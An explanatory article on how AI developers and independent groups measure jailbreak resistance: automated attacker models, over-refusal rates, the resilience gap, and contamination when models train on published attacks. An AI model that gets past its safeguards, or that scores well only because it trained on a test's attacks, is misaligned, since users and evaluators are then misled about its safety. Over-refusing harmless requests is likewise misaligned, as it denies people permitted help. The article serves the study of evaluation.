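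Model comparisons on the static jailbreak test need care because OpenAI told the attacker models to find prompts that worked on its past models. OpenAI acknowledges that low scores for those models are therefore expected. GPT-6 Astra's lead over GPT-5.6 Sol on this test is partly due to that choice, since the attackers did not develop their prompts against Astra. The multi-turn test is fairer in this respect because the attackers adapt to whichever model is being tested.

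OpenAI also had to consider contamination because it uses automated attackers to generate training data. Half of the static prompts come from an attacker that OpenAI kept out of training. A much better result on the other half would suggest that a model had learned to resist particular attackers.

Anthropic's system cards pair harmful requests with harmless ones. For Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reports high rates of harmless responses and among the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model. For Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, it found that responses to users discussing suicide and self-harm had worsened in some ways. Anthropic largely addressed this by changing the system prompt on its consumer website, so people who use the models without that prompt may not get the same improvement.

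Version 0.5 of MLCommons' jailbreak benchmark reports a Resilience Gap, the difference between a model's ordinary safety score and its score under attack, for each hazard and overall. None of the 39 models tested had the same score in both conditions. The attacks were widely shared, so developers may already have trained against them, and a small gap is weak evidence that a model would resist new ones. MLCommons also removed the models' names, so buyers can't use the results to choose a product.

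Independent testing can fill some of these gaps. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes how the research organisation FAR.AI tested four leading models under identical conditions and estimated what it would cost an attacker to jailbreak each one reliably.

### Open release or secrecy?

Publishing a benchmark lets other people find its faults, such as the near-duplicates in AdvBench. Nobody outside OpenAI can examine its Production Benchmarks this way. A company that writes, runs and scores its own test also has an interest in the result.

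The case for secrecy is strongest for transformations that work, because once they are public, attackers can reuse them and developers can train against them, as MAGIC did with those in SORRY-Bench. But secrecy doesn't fully prevent contamination. To test a commercial model, evaluators usually have to send their prompts to the developer's servers, then depend on the developer not to train on them.

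Splitting a benchmark into public and private halves makes some contamination detectable. A model that hasn't trained on AILuminate's 12,000 practice prompts should do about equally well on the 12,000 secret ones. If about 5% of its responses are violations and the prompts are independent, chance would rarely produce a difference of more than 0.6 percentage points. With 220 prompts in each half, that threshold would be about 4 points, so this check needs a large benchmark.

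The comparison would not reveal that a developer had trained on a transformation, because the training would improve the scores on both halves. Evaluators can check for that only by keeping some transformations private, just as OpenAI kept one attacker out of training. They could publish the old prompts each time they replace a private set, so outsiders could check past results without seeing the current test.
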